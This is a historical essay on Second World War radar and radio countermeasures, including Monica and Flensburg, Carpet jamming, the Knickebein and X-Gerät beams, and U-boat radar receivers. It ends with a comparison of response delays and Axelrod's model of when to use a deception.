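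### The warning radar that attracted fighters

The Ju 88 also carried the FuG 227, or Flensburg, a receiver that the British had not known about. It homed on Monica, a small radar in the tail of British bombers that was supposed to warn the crew of a fighter coming up behind. Monica beeped faster as another aircraft approached. Crews disliked it because it also reacted to other bombers, which were always nearby in a dense stream. O'Dell finds that Monica did not reduce losses.

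Monica had to transmit to work, and Flensburg used those transmissions to find the bomber. The intelligence report describes aerials on the front edges of both wings, turned slightly outwards, with two more above and below the right wing. A signal from the left is stronger in the left aerial, so a pilot who turns until both sides are equally strong is flying towards the bomber. The upper and lower aerials do the same for height. Flensburg transmitted nothing, so the bomber crew had no signal to detect.

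In British trials, Flensburg picked up Monica from as far as 130 miles. Air Chief Marshal Harris, who led Bomber Command, immediately ordered his crews to remove Monica from all their aircraft. O'Dell gives no exact date for the order and doesn't say when Flensburg entered service, but he lists Flensburg among the devices night fighters used in the winter of 1943–44, so the Germans had probably been exploiting Monica for at least half a year by the time of the order. Heroes of Our Time's *One of Our Junkers Has Landed* describes Flensburg and SN-2 as the two most important discoveries from the aircraft.

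Removing Monica was unusually easy because bombers could fly without it. German fighters also homed on H2S, the ground-mapping radar, but crews needed it to find their targets, so Harris restricted its use instead of removing it.

Between August 1944 and January 1945, Bomber Command lost only 1.3% of its aircraft on the main night raids. The captured Ju 88 accounts for only part of the improvement, because the advancing Allied armies had also overrun German radar stations in France and Belgium, and German fighter crews were short of fuel and training. O'Dell argues that electronic warfare mattered more than any of these other factors, and his best evidence is eleven trials in June 1945. British bombers flew mock raids against a German air-defence network in Denmark that the fighting had left almost intact, with German crews at some 40 radars. The crews coped with the jamming of their early-warning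 sets but could never tell a decoy raid from a real one. In the most elaborate trial, they lost track of the bombers completely.

The trials are good evidence that the British could still deceive ground controllers who had working equipment. They are weaker evidence about SN-2, because they were held in daylight without night fighters for safety. They also tested all the British methods together, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the long chaff.

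### Carpet and the gun-laying radars

The Americans bombed by day, and at first they did not know whether German gunners used radar in clear weather. They learned that the gunners did in May 1943, when a B-17 bomber carried a British warning receiver over Wilhelmshaven and St Nazaire. The gunners usually combined a bearing taken by eye with a range from a Würzburg radar. The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, ordered enough Carpet jammers for a trial. Carpet was already in production because an army officer, James McRae, had ordered it on his own initiative.

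On 8 October 1943, 42 bombers carried Carpet to Bremen. Technicians had tuned the jammers half a megahertz apart, so that the aircraft in one formation together covered all the frequencies that Würzburgs then used. Price gives the losses on the first four raids:

| Date in October 1943 | Target | With Carpet: lost / sent | Without Carpet: lost / sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Bremen | 1 / 42 (2.4%) | 29 / 327 (8.8%) |
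| 9 | Gdynia | 4 / 52 (7.7%) | 24 / 311 (7.7%) |
| 10 | Münster | 2 / 40 (5.0%) | 28 / 211 (13.3%) |
| 14 | Schweinfurt | 7 / 52 (13.5%) | 53 / 217 (24.4%) |
| Total | | 14 / 186 (7.5%) | 134 / 1,066 (12.6%) |

Carpet cannot have caused all of the difference in losses by protecting bombers from the guns. That autumn about two-thirds of American bomber losses were due to fighters, which did not use Würzburg to aim. On that basis, flak brought down at most about 4.2 of every 100 bombers sent by the groups without Carpet. The difference in loss rates is 5.1 per 100, more than jamming could have saved even if it had silenced every gun. Carpet might also have saved some bombers from fighters by reducing the number that fell out of formation with flak damage. But the jammers were all in two bomb groups, which may have been luckier or better placed in the formation. At the other groups' loss rate,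 these two would have lost 23 aircraft instead of 14, and one bad encounter with fighters could produce a difference of nine.

The Germans had prepared better for jamming than for chaff. After British paratroops captured a Würzburg in February 1942, the German air force asked Telefunken, which made the radar, to find a way to spread the sets over more frequencies. The original sets worked between 553 and 566 MHz (the A band), and Telefunken's modification, called Wismar, added 517 to 529 MHz (the B band). A good crew could change frequency within a band in under a minute, but changing bands took about four minutes and needed a mechanic. The Germans began fitting Wismar immediately after the first Carpet raids and had modified many sets by March 1944.

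The Americans had little trouble finding out which frequencies the German radars were using. A few B-17s carried receivers on ordinary raids, and each week a headquarters section sent every heavy-bomber unit a chart of them. In May 1944, B-24 bombers of the 44th Bomb Group began jamming the B band with Carpet jammers that an operator could tune in flight. The operator searched the band until he heard the growl of a radar, then adjusted the jammer until a sound like rushing water covered it. From time to time he had to switch the jammer off briefly to check whether the radar was still following.

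But in May fewer than one American heavy bomber in ten had a Carpet. The second band had nearly doubled the range of frequencies to cover, and the Americans were now flying in smaller formations, so each formation needed jammers on a higher proportion of its aircraft. Factories were producing plenty of Carpets, but when Earl Cullum, an engineer from the Radio Research Laboratory, visited a bomber base that summer, he was shocked to find that hardly any had arrived. After he alerted the Pentagon, investigators found the missing Carpets in a depot in Cincinnati, where the officer in charge did not know what they were for and was waiting for instructions. The number of Carpet installations for barrage jamming in the Eighth Air Force then rose from 120 on 10 October to 1,342 on 1 November and 3,460 at the end of December.

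Carpet thus had its greatest effect more than a year after its first use. The sudden increase surprised the Germans, who had been coping fairly well over the summer. Carpet also worked better with chaff, which the American bombers had been dropping since December 1943. When a Würzburg crew changed frequency to escape jamming, they had to readjust Würzlaus, the attachment that helped them see through chaff, and this took too long during an attack. A replacement that avoided this problem was not available in quantity until November 1944, and by then there was often too much chaff and jamming for it to help much.

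German operators estimated that, when they could find a clear frequency, they could track for about three minutes before the Americans jammed it. Finding another clear frequency in the same band took a minute, so they could track for three minutes in every four. If they had to change bands, they could track for only three minutes in every seven. At the end of 1944 they gained a third band, from 440 to 470 MHz, with strict orders to use it only when absolutely necessary so that the Americans would not discover it.

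The more permanent answer was radar on much shorter wavelengths, which the Germans had wanted since they captured an H2S set in early 1943. The first such station did not begin operational trials until around the end of 1944, and it was still the only one when the war ended. Price blames the delay on constant emergency work to make older radars resist jamming and chaff.

### How much did the jamming weaken the guns?

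In June 1945 the laboratory's English branch estimated, mainly from questioning German prisoners, that chaff and Carpet together had reduced radar-directed flak to about a quarter of its normal effectiveness. Fifteen Würzburg operators said how often they could follow a target through heavy jamming. Their answers ranged from never (five men) to 80% of the time and averaged 30%. Three generals put radar performance at 30% of its earlier standard, while a radar officer from Hamburg said 10%. The estimates averaged 22% for the ability to track and 26.5% for the effect of the guns.

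A separate calculation used ammunition figures from one of the generals. He said that the 88-millimetre guns around Berlin needed 800 rounds to shoot down a bomber in favourable conditions and about 3,000 when jamming forced them to fire without radar. By these figures, each round fired without radar was 26.7% as effective as one fired in favourable conditions.

The estimates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. The prisoners were mostly guessing, they estimated different things, and the investigators gave every estimate the same weight. The "unfavourable" conditions probably included bad weather as well as jamming. The investigators warned against taking the figures at face value. The figures are reasonable evidence that jamming greatly weakened radar-directed fire, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 75% loss of effectiveness from a loss of, say, 60% or 85%.

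The effect on all flak was smaller, because gunners could still aim by eye in clear weather. The investigators estimated that 40% of Eighth Air Force missions met cloud thick enough to make radar necessary:

overall effectiveness = 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 25% = 70%

Even this reduction did not appear immediately in the loss figures. When the Germans could not aim by radar, they fired barrages where they expected the bombers to be. On 25 October 1944, 720 American bombers attacked Hamburg through cloud. The city's heavy guns fired 24,416 rounds, nearly all of them in barrages, and destroyed one bomber. Munitions factories could not keep up with that rate of fire, so between October and December the Germans restricted barrages to their most important targets. The drop in losses to flak in cloudy weather became obvious only after that. Until then, a count of lost bombers would have missed much of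 jamming's effect on the Germans, who were using up ammunition on barrages.

The barrages were partly a deception, intended to persuade American crews that their jammers did not work. A German colonel who questioned captured airmen after one raid on Berlin found that they thought the flak had been very accurate, although the Germans considered it a failure. American crews in Italy also had doubts about their equipment. Robert Buss, a technical adviser there, reported that some deliberately did not use their chaff and Carpet because of rumours about harmful effects, and he doubted that crews were using more than a fifth of the equipment. To correct this, two colleagues spent three months lecturing to more than 20,000 men. By then, most of the airmen who had seen the flak become less accurate when chaff first arrived had finished their tours and gone home.

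## Which step delayed wartime responses most?

The longest wartime delays came before work on the right remedy began, while the responding side suspected nothing or suspected the wrong thing. The British took most of a year to notice SN-2, the German night-fighter radar, and then needed only weeks to counter it. In two other contests, the responding side noticed the problem fairly soon but got the cause wrong. In 1940 the British misjudged one of the radio beams that guided German bombers, and in 1943 the German navy spent about six months mistaken about how Allied aircraft were finding its U-boats. Beams and radars are not themselves deceptions, but countering them took the same five steps.

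### Knickebein

In 1940 a night bomber's main difficulty was finding its target. The German air force used a system called Knickebein ("crooked leg"), adapted from a radio aid for landing airliners in bad weather. A transmitter sent out two narrow, overlapping beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other Morse dashes. Where they overlapped, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes and the pilot heard a steady note. He followed that note until he crossed another beam, and dropped his bombs there. *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, puts the accuracy at roughly a square mile, which was good enough for bombing a city.

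The British first learned of Knickebein from documents and prisoners. Wrecked bombers revealed little about it, because crews heard its beams on the ordinary landing receiver that German bombers already carried. Today I Found Out's *Battle of the Beams* (2024) traces the first clue to a Heinkel that came down in March 1940, and describes a captured navigator who eventually admitted that Knickebein was a navigation aid "like X-Gerät". An NSA history dates the British interception of a German message about Knickebein to 5 June. In the translation quoted by HistoryNet, "Cleves Knickebein" was "established" at a latitude and longitude in the north Midlands of England.

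R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, concluded that the Germans could bomb England blind by following a radio beam. A leading authority on radio waves objected that a short-wave beam from Germany could not bend far enough round the earth for a bomber over England to receive it. The objection nearly stopped the search, but Churchill personally ordered a test. The argument was settled on the evening of 21 June, 16 days after the intercept, when an Anson aircraft with an American police radio picked up dashes at 30 MHz. About 20 miles north of its airfield, the dashes merged into a steady note in a lane less than half a mile wide that passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines.

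The first jammers were hospital diathermy sets (machines that warm the body with radio waves) that engineers modified and placed in vehicles and police stations. In a talk to the Royal Air Force Historical Society, Alfred Price said the new jamming organisation, No. 80 Wing, was ready exactly two months after Churchill ordered it. That was about two weeks before the mass night raids on London began on 7 September.

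The jamming worked, though perhaps by frightening German crews rather than by hiding the beams. A diathermy set radiated about 150 watts in all directions, while Knickebein concentrated 500 watts in a narrow beam. German crews told Price that they could usually hear the signal through the interference. They worried because the British evidently knew where the beams were and might send fighters along them. The RAF tried this and shot nobody down, but most crews still refused to fly in the beams over England. *The Blitz* also reports this fear, and adds that experienced crews could disregard the jamming. It also describes subtler methods that retransmitted the German signals to widen or "bend" a beam. Price denies that the RAF ever bent one deliberately.

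### The wrong tone at Coventry

X-Gerät was more elaborate, and only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had the equipment and training to use it. One beam marked the route and three more crossed it shortly before the target. A clock timed the bomber between the last two crossings to find its ground speed, and the bombs then fell automatically at the calculated point. The unit dropped incendiaries so that the rest of the force could aim at the fires.

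British intelligence learned of X-Gerät in the autumn of 1940, partly from decrypted messages. On 8 November, in a report quoted by the history website Ghostbombers, the head of No. 80 Wing, Group Captain Addison, dismissed Knickebein as inaccurate but warned that "the select few of KG 100" were doing much better with the new beams. By mid-November, his wing had the first few Bromide jammers, which sent out Morse dashes on the new frequencies.

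On the night of 14 November, 13 of the unit's Heinkels led a force of more than 400 bombers to Coventry. One Bromide stood beneath their route and had no effect. According to Price, it was probably transmitting on the correct radio frequency, but its dashes had an audible tone of 1,500 hertz, as in Knickebein, instead of the 2,000 hertz that X-Gerät used. The German receiver had a filter that let through only the right tone, so it removed the jamming.

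The sources disagree about how this happened. *The Blitz* says only that the British at first had no jammer for the correct frequency range. Hackaday's *Beeping the Enemy into Submission* (2018), a hobbyist's account, says that somebody had measured the tone wrongly and that the British considered the error irrelevant when it was discovered. If so, they knew the tone's correct frequency before they understood why it mattered. In Price's account, they understood only after the raid, when intelligence officers examined a captured receiver. Engineers then corrected the jammers at top priority.

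No later raid under Kampfgruppe 100's guidance was as concentrated as the one on Coventry, so British intelligence concluded that the corrected jammers had worked. Price believed this too, until he attended a reunion of the unit's aircrew. Half a dozen former radio operators remembered many kinds of interference, but nothing like Morse dashes. Hubert Langerfeld, who had been responsible for setting up the beams, explained that the designers had expected jamming. Before a raid, the Germans switched on false beams early and tuned them conspicuously. They usually switched on the real ones only a few minutes before the first bombers reached the target. Price found that jamming had been effective only four times in the unit's raid reports, once in December 1940, once in March 1941 and twice in May.

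Memories more than half a century old are weak evidence, but the raid reports are much stronger. *The Blitz* also mentions the late switching, but says it made the German system less efficient and takes it as a sign that British jamming had impressed the Germans. Both accounts may be partly right. Some British officers also had doubts about the jamming at the time. *Ghostbombers* quotes an intelligence section that asked, around the end of 1940, whether the Germans could have bombed Coventry, Sheffield and London so accurately without the beams. The section recommended destroying the transmitters if jamming did not work, even if that took heavy sacrifices.

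Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War*, is the best-known account, but in it he judges work he took part in. The official history supports him on the events of June 1940. The effect of the wrong tone is more doubtful, because the evidence from Kampfgruppe 100 does not fit the familiar British version. The night of the Coventry raid was clear with a full moon, and the city had many old timbered buildings and weak gun defences. Crews from the following bombers told Price that they could have found the city without help. The wrong tone certainly made the jammer useless that night, but a working jammer might not have saved much of Coventry.

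The third system, Y-Gerät, needed only one beam. A ground station sent a signal to the bomber, the bomber sent it back, and the delay gave the distance. Because the aircraft had to transmit, the British could pick up its reply and return a false one, and by early 1941 they were doing so from the BBC's idle television transmitter in north London. This response was fast because the British already had listening stations, a jamming organisation and a good idea of what to listen for from the first two rounds of the contest. The contest ended soon afterwards, when most of the German bombers left for the invasion of the Soviet Union in June.

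### A radar that Metox could not hear

The first Allied radars for hunting U-boats used wavelengths of about 1.5 metres and entered service in early 1941. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a study by the US Navy's codebreaking section, describes the German response. Aircraft were appearing too often to have found the boats by eye, so the Germans suspected a detection device, and in the spring of 1942 they captured one. By the summer they had tested a remedy, a simple receiver that picked up the radar's transmissions from perhaps six miles away and gave the crew time to dive. The set, called Metox after the Paris firm that made it, worked, though it broke down often and could not show where a signal came from.

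Metox could not receive wavelengths below 60 centimetres. In February and March 1943, six or seven months after Metox appeared, Allied aircraft began to use a 10-centimetre radar. Some captains reported attacks by aircraft "without radar", but Hartenstein, the captain of U-156, understood immediately. On 7 March he signalled, "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless."

His superiors already had evidence that he was right. In early February a British bomber had come down near Rotterdam with a 10-centimetre H2S set on board. About three weeks later, according to German naval records quoted on Ghostbombers, the head of naval ordnance reported that a device in a captured English aircraft worked on 5.7 centimetres. The figure was wrong, but he correctly concluded that German receivers, which picked up nothing below 20 centimetres, would not detect such a radar. Admiral Dönitz, the head of the navy,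 connected the report with two recent losses. According to another entry from early March, also on Ghostbombers, the boats' receivers had apparently stopped detecting aircraft "because they have gone over to new wavelengths".

The navy had the essential information within a month, and several of its officers had drawn the right conclusion from it, but that conclusion took another six months to displace the others. Morse and Kimball's account, in which the news took some six months to reach the navy, therefore needs correcting.

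The first rival theory was that the radar signal had moved outside the range of hearing, so in March engineers added a visual indicator, the "Magic Eye", to Metox. Some Allied naval aircraft in the Mediterranean happened to be using such a signal, and the Magic Eye detected them. OP-20-G concludes that this success persuaded the German technicians for perhaps two months that they had solved the problem. The next theory was infrared detection, prompted by reports of a dull red glow from attacking aircraft. Some boats carried infrared detectors to test it, but these were so difficult to use that the trials were inconclusive, and the navy held on to the theory all summer.

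The most damaging theory was that Metox itself gave the boats away. It was a reasonable theory, because all receivers of this type radiate a little and tests showed that Metox radiated strongly. The Allies had also considered homing on Metox, but gave up because it was too difficult from an aircraft. On 2 August the U-boat Command told four boats to switch Metox off. Three days later it reviewed the situation in its war diary, translated in U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*. Germany had lost 34 boats in July, and the Command called it "conceivable", though not certain, that Metox had guided aircraft to many of them. On that basis it cancelled all sailings until it could fit each boat with a new receiver, and put off a return to the North Atlantic convoy routes from early September to the end of the month. In mid-August it banned Metox entirely, and captains had to remove an essential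 part and lock it away.

The new receiver, Wanze, radiated about a twenty-fifth as much as Metox. It covered wavelengths of 120 to 150 centimetres and could not detect the 10-centimetre radar, so it should have made little difference. But on 8 September the Command recorded that aircraft had spotted or attacked hardly any boats carrying Wanze, and five days later it told crews that the situation had "changed materially in your favour", according to Ghostbombers.

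The improvement was probably real, since the Allied sweep rate in the Bay of Biscay did fall that autumn. But the Command had changed several things at once. The four boats that switched off Metox on 2 August also had orders to stay close to the Spanish coast and remain submerged by day. The boats that sailed with Wanze travelled alone and spread out across the Bay, whereas in July boats had crossed in groups. Any of these changes could have reduced sightings. To find out whether Metox was to blame, the Command would have had to compare boats on the same route that differed only in their receivers. It had good reasons not to risk crews on such a trial, but it treated the fall in sightings as equally strong evidence against Metox.

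With Knickebein, Jones also faced a respected expert with a wrong theory, but a night flight over the Midlands could show who was right. To test its own theories, the German navy would have had to carry a centimetre-wave receiver to sea, and it did not send out boats equipped to study every type of Allied radar until February and April 1944. The Allies sank the first two, U-406 and U-473. The navy's wrong theories may also have persisted partly because crews could act on them immediately, by switching off a set or painting a hull, while countering a new radar required a new receiver.

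By September 1943 the U-boat Command had accepted that the Allies were using centimetre waves. Naxos, a receiver for these waves, followed almost at once, which suggests that engineers had been working on it well before the Command was convinced. The early version's aerial contained fragile porcelain rods, and the crew had to put it up each time the boat surfaced and take it down before diving. In January 1944 the captain of U-625 was lost at sea because of trouble removing the aerial before a crash dive. The warning range was so short that the set was nearly useless until a better aerial, Fliege, arrived in early February.

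Concern about radiation from the boats' own receivers persisted even after the right diagnosis. An order of 7 October, which U-boat Archive reproduces, banned even the crews' commercial radio sets until research on radiation was complete. On 5 November the Command forbade the first version of Wanze because nobody had proved it free of radiation. Ghostbombers' *November 1943* quotes a message from later that month which recommended Naxos and two other receivers for covering all the important wavelengths "without the drawbacks due to radiation".

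By a rough estimate, the misdiagnosis prolonged the radar's advantage by about six months. The navy accepted the centimetre-radar explanation in September 1943 and had an effective receiver about five months later, in February 1944. If it had started in early March, when its own records already contained that explanation, the same work would have finished in August. The true figure may be lower, because some work on Naxos was evidently under way during the summer, so an earlier start would have saved less time.

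### Eight cases compared

The table gives dates for eight wartime responses. The rows on chaff, the running commentary, SN-2 and Carpet come from the chronologies already described. A tilde marks an uncertain date. Where only the month is known, day counts use the middle of the month. Two dates in the remedy column mean that the first remedy was partial.

| What the other side had to counter | First use | Noticed | Diagnosed | Remedy fielded | Total days |
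|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | ~5 June 1940 | March 1940 | 21 June 1940 | ~21 Aug 1940 | ~75 |
| X-Gerät | ~Aug 1940 | ~Sept 1940 | ~late Nov 1940 | ~Dec 1940 | ~120 |
| 1.5-metre aircraft radar | ~Feb 1941 | Unknown | ~April 1942 | ~Aug 1942 | ~550 |
| 10-centimetre aircraft radar | ~1 March 1943 | ~Early March 1943 | ~Sept 1943 | ~Oct 1943 (weak); ~early Feb 1944 | ~230; ~340 |
| Chaff | 24 July 1943 | Same night | ~Same night | 17 Aug 1943 (tactics); ~Jan 1944 (SN-2) | 24; ~175 |
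| Running commentary | 27 July 1943 | ~Same night | ~Same night | ~Late Aug 1943 | ~30 |
| SN-2 | ~Aug–Oct 1943 | 13 July 1944 | ~16 July 1944 | ~Late July–Sept 1944 | ~280–380 |
| Carpet | 8 Oct 1943 | ~Same day | ~Oct 1943 | ~March 1944 | ~160 |

Noticing took longest for SN-2, and probably for the 1.5-metre radar, although nobody has dated when the Germans first suspected that radar. Diagnosis took longest for the 10-centimetre radar. It also took longest for X-Gerät if the wrong tone counts as a misdiagnosis. That is debatable, because the British knew by October what the system was for and roughly how it worked.

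In the other four cases, the remedy took most of the time. Inventing it seems to have taken little, because each first remedy relied on equipment, tactics or a design that already existed. The rest went into building, fitting and organising. Production was clearly the longest step only for Carpet, where the Germans had to modify radars all over the country.

Noticing or diagnosis was the slowest step in four of the eight cases. Those four responses lasted about 320 days on average, using the midpoint of each range. The other four averaged about 70 days, or 110 if the response to chaff is counted as ending only when most fighters had SN-2. The groups overlap, since the response to Carpet, in the second group, took longer than the response to X-Gerät, in the first. But all three responses that took more than 200 days are in the first group.

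Eight cases are too few to establish how common each kind of delay was. Even if they were a random sample, a count of four out of eight would be consistent with a true share between about 16% and 84%. The selection also probably over-represents slow and mistaken diagnoses, because historians write more about a navy that painted its submarines against infrared detectors the enemy was not using than about a jammer that a competent technician retuned the same week. The cases are not independent either. SN-2 was part of the German response to chaff, and the 10-centimetre radar restored the advantage that Metox had taken away.

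Some of the longest intervals may also have other causes. Few aircraft carried the 1.5-metre radar in early 1941, so the Germans had little to notice at first, and part of the 550 days reflects slow Allied production. The totals also depend on the choice of dates. For example, if a remedy for X-Gerät must have worked regularly to count, then on Price's evidence the British never fielded one.

The table also leaves out every response that came too late to be used. The Germans' shorter-wave gun-laying radar, for example, never got beyond trials, so it has no date for the fifth column. Invention and production were probably the slowest steps more often than these eight cases suggest, because the projects they delayed most were the least likely to be finished.

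## When does it pay to hold a deception back?

Using a deception gives the enemy a reason to look for a way to counter it, so anyone with a good trick has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a better occasion. Britain had tested chaff successfully more than a year before using it over Hamburg, and Germany had its own version, but both held back mainly for fear that the enemy would copy it. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, has modelled a different reason for waiting, that a trick may not work again after its first use. In his model, the faster the enemy reacts, the more reason a deceiver has to save his tricks.

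### Why both sides waited

In 1937 the physicist Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser during the war, suggested scattering foil strips, later called chaff. Churchill recalls in *The Hinge of Fate* (1950) that the experts were doubtful and that nobody tested the idea until early 1942. The trials succeeded, and the bomber force wanted to use chaff at once. Fighter Command objected that British defences would be just as helpless if German bombers attacked as they had in 1940 and dropped chaff too. It wanted to keep chaff secret at least until Britain had a remedy.

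According to Furner, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28*, other opponents included the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison; Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941; and, for a time, even the senior staff officer at Bomber Command. Churchill does not mention that Lindemann, who had proposed chaff, later argued against using it. Harris always wanted to use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes his view that evenly matched industrial nations should not hide a device from an enemy "for fear of giving him something he doesn't already have".

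Secrecy also delayed research. In the summer of 1942, security rules stopped American tests of airdropped foil, so the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard could do only theoretical work. According to Price, L. J. Chu calculated how strips scatter radio waves, and his report was then put in a safe. Some months later, the astronomer Fred Whipple saw from Chu's formulas that a pound of foil gives the strongest echo when cut into very thin strips of the right length. The British tested this immediately, and the RAF ordered a large stock and stored it until it had permission to use it. Foil dropped in early 1942 would probably have been cruder and scarcer than the foil dropped in July 1943.

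Harris was right that the Germans already had the idea. *Düppel considerations*, a web page on German radar history, summarises a timetable that the historian Fritz Trenkle dated to about December 1943. The timetable lists a 19 January 1942 conference of professors on the threat from chaff. The German air ministry called for immediate countermeasures on 29 October, and on 10 December it told a scientist named Plendl to start developing them. On 6 January 1943 the test centre at Werneuchen suggested investigating the method behind Würzlaus. Engineers demonstrated a version of the attachment there on 10 August, 17 days after the first Hamburg raid.

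These dates do not fit the story that Göring's ban stopped even work on remedies. The ban may have covered less than that, or officials may have worked around it. The timetable dates from after Hamburg, when those responsible had a motive to show they had foreseen chaff, so it may exaggerate how much they had done. But if it is even roughly right, German engineers were already looking for a remedy while Britain was still keeping chaff secret.

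Göring held back Düppel, the German chaff, because he shared Fighter Command's worry. Churchill and the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* both say the Germans feared that the British would use it against them. Since each side already knew about chaff, using it first would reveal little, but it would leave the other side with no reason to hold back.

The two fears cannot both have been well founded at once. Chaff helps whichever side is bombing, so if both used it, the side with more bombers would gain on balance. Once most German bombers had left for the Soviet Union, it was mainly Germany that had reason to worry. But the British could not be sure of this. Churchill writes that even in the summer of 1943 nobody knew for certain how strong the German bomber force was, and that it would have been very discouraging if raids had resumed and the defences had done worse than three years earlier.

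### The decision of June 1943

Churchill called a staff conference on 22 June 1943 to settle the argument. He and the commanders assumed that the Germans had already thought of chaff. They reckoned that, because the German bomber force was declining and the British one was growing, Britain would gain more from chaff than Germany would, even if the Germans copied it. The experts expected chaff to cut bomber losses by more than a third. Furner adds that Fighter Command dropped its objections only after seeing evidence that a revised airborne radar could tell aircraft from foil. The conference agreed to release chaff as soon as the Germans could no longer harm the invasion of Sicily, which began in July, by copying it. It also gave the highest priority to countermeasures at home. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) likewise says the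 Allies changed their minds because of their growing air superiority.

The Germans did copy it, and Military Wiki's *Chaff (radar countermeasure)* dates their first use to the night of 7/8 October 1943, 75 days after Hamburg. Their strips were 80 centimetres long, which suits a radar wavelength of about 1.6 metres. British night fighters had used 1.5-metre radar in 1940 but had 10-centimetre sets by 1942, so Düppel lost some of its value while Göring was keeping it secret. When the Germans used it in raids on London between February and May 1944, British fighters often found the bombers anyway.

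Churchill thought that, on the whole, Britain had released chaff "at about the right time", while Harris thought the government's fears were foolish. Churchill's claim that bomber losses never returned to their earlier level weakens his case, because losses averaged 6.3% in January 1944, higher than the roughly 5% that Furner gives for mid-1943.

The losses caused by the delay can be roughly estimated. At a 5% loss rate, a raid by 750 bombers lost about 260 airmen. If chaff had cut losses by a third, each such raid would have saved 12 or 13 bombers and nearly 90 men. Multiplying this by the number of raids flown during the wait would overstate the losses, because the Germans would also have started to recover earlier. Chaff lost about half its effect over Hamburg within a week, and in 1942 it would have protected a smaller force during that week. The wait only postponed this short-lived benefit,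 but it also deprived bombers of an extra year of lasting protection from the guns. Price estimates that jamming of all kinds saved 1,000 bombers over the whole war, so using chaff earlier would probably have saved hundreds at most.

### A rule for timing

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers double agents, broken codes, new weapons and other means of surprising an opponent. Using one usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide when the occasion is important enough. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the 1979 model to attacks on computers through flaws the victim has not yet found.

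In each period (a year, say), the deceiver sees how much is at stake, s. He doesn't know what future stakes will be, but he knows how likely each level is. The model has four other quantities:

- S is the chance that a trick he uses now will still work next period.
- P is the chance that a trick he keeps will still work next period.
- w is the discount, so that a gain of 1 next period is worth w today.
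- V is the value of owning a working trick, before he sees the period's stakes.

If he uses the trick, he gains s now and still has it next period with probability S, which is worth s + wSV. If he keeps it, he has only the chance of using it later, which is worth wPV. He should therefore use it when

s + wSV > wPV

or, rearranged,

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected value lost by using the trick. Using it lowers its chance of survival by P − S, and a surviving trick would be worth wV.

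To apply the rule, the deceiver needs to know V, which itself depends on how he uses the trick. Suppose he uses it whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Let p be the chance that they do, and G the average stakes when they do. Then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and that w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.2. If the deceiver waits for a 4 or better, p is 1/2 and G is 5. The numerator is 2.5 and the denominator is 1 − 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.63, or 0.505, so V is 4.95. The table gives V for every threshold, both for this trick and for one that usually survives being used.

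| Use the trick at stakes of | V if S = 0.2 | V if S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.27 | 12.50 |
| 2 or more | 4.66 | 12.58 |
| 3 or more | 4.92 | 12.00 |
| 4 or more | 4.95 | 10.64 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 8.33 |
| 6 only | 3.39 | 4.88 |

With S = 0.2, the best threshold is 4. The rule gives the same threshold, because w(P − S)V is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95, or 3.12, so stakes of 3 are too low and stakes of 4 are high enough. With S = 0.8, the loss from using the trick falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 12.58, or 1.13, so the deceiver should use it at stakes of 2 or more.

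S and P do not include the harm from copying, which worried Britain and Germany most, so it has to be subtracted from the stakes. If a raid is worth 5 but German copying would do 3 units of damage, the net stakes are 2, which is below the threshold of 3.12. If the German bomber force shrinks until copying would do only 1 unit of damage, the same raid has net stakes of 4 and the British should use chaff. Although nobody did this calculation at the time, that is roughly what happened between early 1942 and June 1943.

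### Fast and slow remedies

If the enemy quickly finds a remedy, S is low, so the deceiver waits for a big occasion. If the remedy is slow, S is close to P, so he gains almost nothing by waiting and may as well use the trick on ordinary days. Software remedies can be slow. Axelrod and Iliev cite research showing that attacks through previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, and that about 30% of published flaws were still unrepaired after a month.

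One of Axelrod and Iliev's case studies is about rare earths, minerals used in electronics. In September 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of them. It stopped exporting them during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to save the threat for a more important dispute, because it would have lasted for years if unused.

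A defender who counters deceptions quickly may get a false sense of security. If his enemies are saving their best tricks, he will meet few of them on unimportant days and learn little from those days about how he will do when it matters. This may be why Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. He also suggested that better observation could increase the potential for deception. Chaff, for example, could do so much damage only because the Germans had built their night defence around radar.

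Looking for remedies in advance has the opposite effect from reacting quickly. It lowers P, because a trick may become useless while its owner is saving it. If P in the example falls to 0.3 while S stays at 0.2, the deceiver loses only about 0.4 by using the trick, and so should use it whatever the stakes. If the German timetable is right, P for chaff was falling from late 1942, and Britain had more reason to use it soon than the British knew.

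The spread of stakes also matters. Suppose the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.2, the best plan is to wait for 16 or 32. Using the trick at the first opportunity gives up 36% of its value, compared with 14% when the stakes run evenly from 1 to 6.

### Does the best trick draw the fastest counter?

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, argues in *Strategy* (1987) that success in war tends to undermine itself because the enemy reacts most strongly to whatever hurts him most. A very effective device therefore draws the fastest counter, and a less effective one may outlast it. In the model, the best tricks would have the lowest S, so a deceiver should be especially careful about when to use them.

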